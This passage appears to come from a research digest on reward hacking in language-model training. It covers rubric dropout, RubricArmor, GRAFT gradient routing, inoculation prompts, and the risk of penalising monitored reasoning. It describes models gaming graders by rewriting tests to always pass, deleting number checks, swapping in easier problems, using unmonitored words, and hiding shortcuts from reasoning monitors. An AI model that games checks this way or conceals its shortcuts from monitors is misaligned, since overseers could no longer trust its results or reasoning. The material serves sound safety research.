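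Suppose one answer leads its rivals by six points because of a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of six criteria. If training drops each criterion half the time, both leads shrink by half on average. But the first lead disappears in half the steps, and the second in only one step out of 64. A trick aimed at one criterion therefore earns a much less reliable reward than an answer that is better in many ways. The researchers offer this as an intuition and haven't established that it explains their results.

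One experiment trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the reference judge. Every 20 training steps, both judges graded answers to questions from outside the training data. The table gives the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Subject | Share of criteria dropped | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
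|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the best score in medicine and raised it by about two points in science. It mainly slowed the decline after the peak. The decline was still large in science, where the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who could recognise the peak, for instance by tracking Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap, would do better to stop there, so dropout is most useful to a developer who can't.

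Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical model slightly worse than one trained the ordinary way, probably because the rest no longer covered everything that matters. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate a model's answers, also did worse than ordinary training. The researchers suspect that it concentrates the reward on the criteria the model is learning to game.

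Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. One medical rubric covered nursemaid's elbow, an injury common in small children, and three of its criteria gave credit for saying that it becomes rare after about age five. If training drops each criterion independently with a 50% chance, all three disappear together in only one step out of eight. The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which improved the reference score in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The grouping is imperfect, and two criteria in the same rubric about the age of peak incidence ended up in different groups.

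Most of these results come from single training runs, and scores varied between runs in the one setting that was repeated. With about half the criteria dropped, the 4-billion-parameter medical model averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The size of any one gain is therefore weaker evidence for dropout than the fact that it helped in both subjects and at most model sizes.

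Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric's writer forgot. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such omissions before training begins. In one example, an AI-written rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

The RubricArmor method has an AI attacker write an answer that should satisfy the rubric but do the task badly. The attack succeeds if the grader gives the answer full marks and a separate quality judge confirms a serious defect. Another AI agent then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria remain. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

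Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote directly gave the better answer a higher score 70.1% of the time, counting ties as half. The best existing method reached 74.0% and RubricArmor 77.1%. RubricArmor reached 72.8% when the system wrote test answers without trying to exploit the rubric, so much of the gain came from the attempts to exploit it. When the researchers used the rubrics to train three models, RubricArmor gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

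The same Gemini model served as the attacker, the quality judge, the repairer and the reviewer. If the model is wrong about a subject, the quality judge will probably miss the same error in an answer, and the rubric will keep rewarding it. Seven rounds of attack are also far fewer than the attempts a model makes during training. The pair test measures how well a rubric ranks ordinary answers, not how well it withstands thousands of steps of optimisation.

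### Confining what a model learns from cheating

During training, developers often use a monitor, a program or AI model that looks for cheating, and penalise whatever it flags. If the monitor misses some forms of cheating, training can steer the model towards those forms. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues), published on Anthropic's alignment blog in October 2026, proposes a solution. The work came from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, and one of the paper's seven authors works at Anthropic.

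*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a very small model that answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earned 1 point, and each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" mistakenly earned another 0.1. The monitor detected all of these words except "indeed". When the researchers penalised the words it detected, the model learned to use "indeed", for example by answering that a banana is indeed yellow.

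Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new parameters to the model: a "retain" set for wanted behaviour and a "forget" set for unwanted behaviour. Both are active when the model attempts the task. Training adjusts only the forget set if the monitor flags the attempt, and both sets otherwise. The model also practises with the forget set switched off, usually on separate tasks that offer no way to cheat, so that it still works when the researchers delete that set after training. Because the monitor never changes the reward, the model earns no extra reward by evading it.

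In the main test, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. It returned a solution and a program to test it, and earned full reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the check that it used each number once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first kind.

Without a remedy, the model replaced the test in most attempts. With a penalty, it never did so, but it removed the check on the numbers in about 26% of attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have thought the cheating had stopped. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion, and it hardly cheated in any way afterwards. On a version of the task that made cheating impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. Routing the flagged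 attempts was essential, because a version that updated both sets every time still cheated in about 22% of attempts after the deletion.

The undetectable kinds of cheating never developed in this experiment. The model could already earn full reward by replacing the test, so another trick would not have increased its reward. A penalty on the easy trick means the model can earn more by finding a hidden one. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some of the toy tasks the model used undetectable tricks throughout training and lost them only with the deletion. Ward and colleagues suggest two other mechanisms but have only weak evidence for them.

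They also trained the larger Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did. The untrained model cheated on about 30% of them, as did a model trained on the data with every cheating session removed. Most methods produced little cheating without such a prompt, so this test provides less evidence about ordinary use.

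The monitors in the reinforcement learning tests were simple rules with obvious blind spots, and the researchers chose tasks on which penalties were known to backfire. They didn't test AI judges as monitors or measure how often penalties backfire in practice. GRAFT can also reduce performance. If a model learns to cheat every time, it never practises the real task, and some useful skills may end up in the parameters that the researchers delete.

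A simpler approach is to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed, then remove that instruction. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports on Anthropic experiments in which this made cheating much less likely to lead to deception and sabotage. Anthropic uses the technique in training Claude as a backstop, to keep undetected cheating from leading to more dangerous behaviour. In the number puzzle, such a prompt reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the model was worse at the task than with GRAFT. The two methods performed about equally when cheating was possible in only half of the puzzles.

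### When a check becomes a target

A penalty can also spoil evidence that developers rely on. Suppose they read a model's written reasoning to check whether it took a shortcut, then start penalising every shortcut the reasoning mentions. The model will mention fewer shortcuts, which looks like a success, but it may have learned to take them without mentioning them.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can happen. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 1 point only 60% of the time, and the model loses 0.5 points for discussing a shortcut. The model then averages 0.5 for an open shortcut, 0.6 for an honest attempt and 1 for a silent shortcut. The penalty makes an honest attempt score higher than an open shortcut, but a silent shortcut still scores highest. Training therefore favours whatever reasoning happens to leave the shortcut out, even if the model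 has no plan to conceal it.

Without the penalty, the written reasoning is useful evidence because the model gets no reward for making it look good. Adding the penalty means the model is also trained on how its reasoning looks to a judge. Ward and colleagues found a similar pattern in the number puzzle, although their monitor checked the model's programs, not its reasoning.

Other checks carry the same risk. If Anthropic penalised its models whenever a translation of their internal activity mentioned a grader, training might change the activity so that the translation no longer mentioned one, even though the model was still aware of it. The developers would then lose one of their few ways to detect awareness that the model doesn't express.

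The drawback of keeping a check out of the reward is that developers may see a fault they can't directly train away. They can still return to an earlier version of the model or fix the task that encouraged the fault, as Anthropic did when it removed the environments that had rewarded guessing passwords. Ward and colleagues suggest that developers with several monitors use some for penalties and others only to decide which parameters to update.

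A check that is never part of the reward can still become less reliable if a team uses it to choose between training runs, because picking the run that scores best is a form of best-of-n sampling. Choosing among ten runs puts far less optimization pressure on the check than thousands of training steps would. But a team that keeps retraining until a model passes may end up with one that passes because of the check's mistakes.
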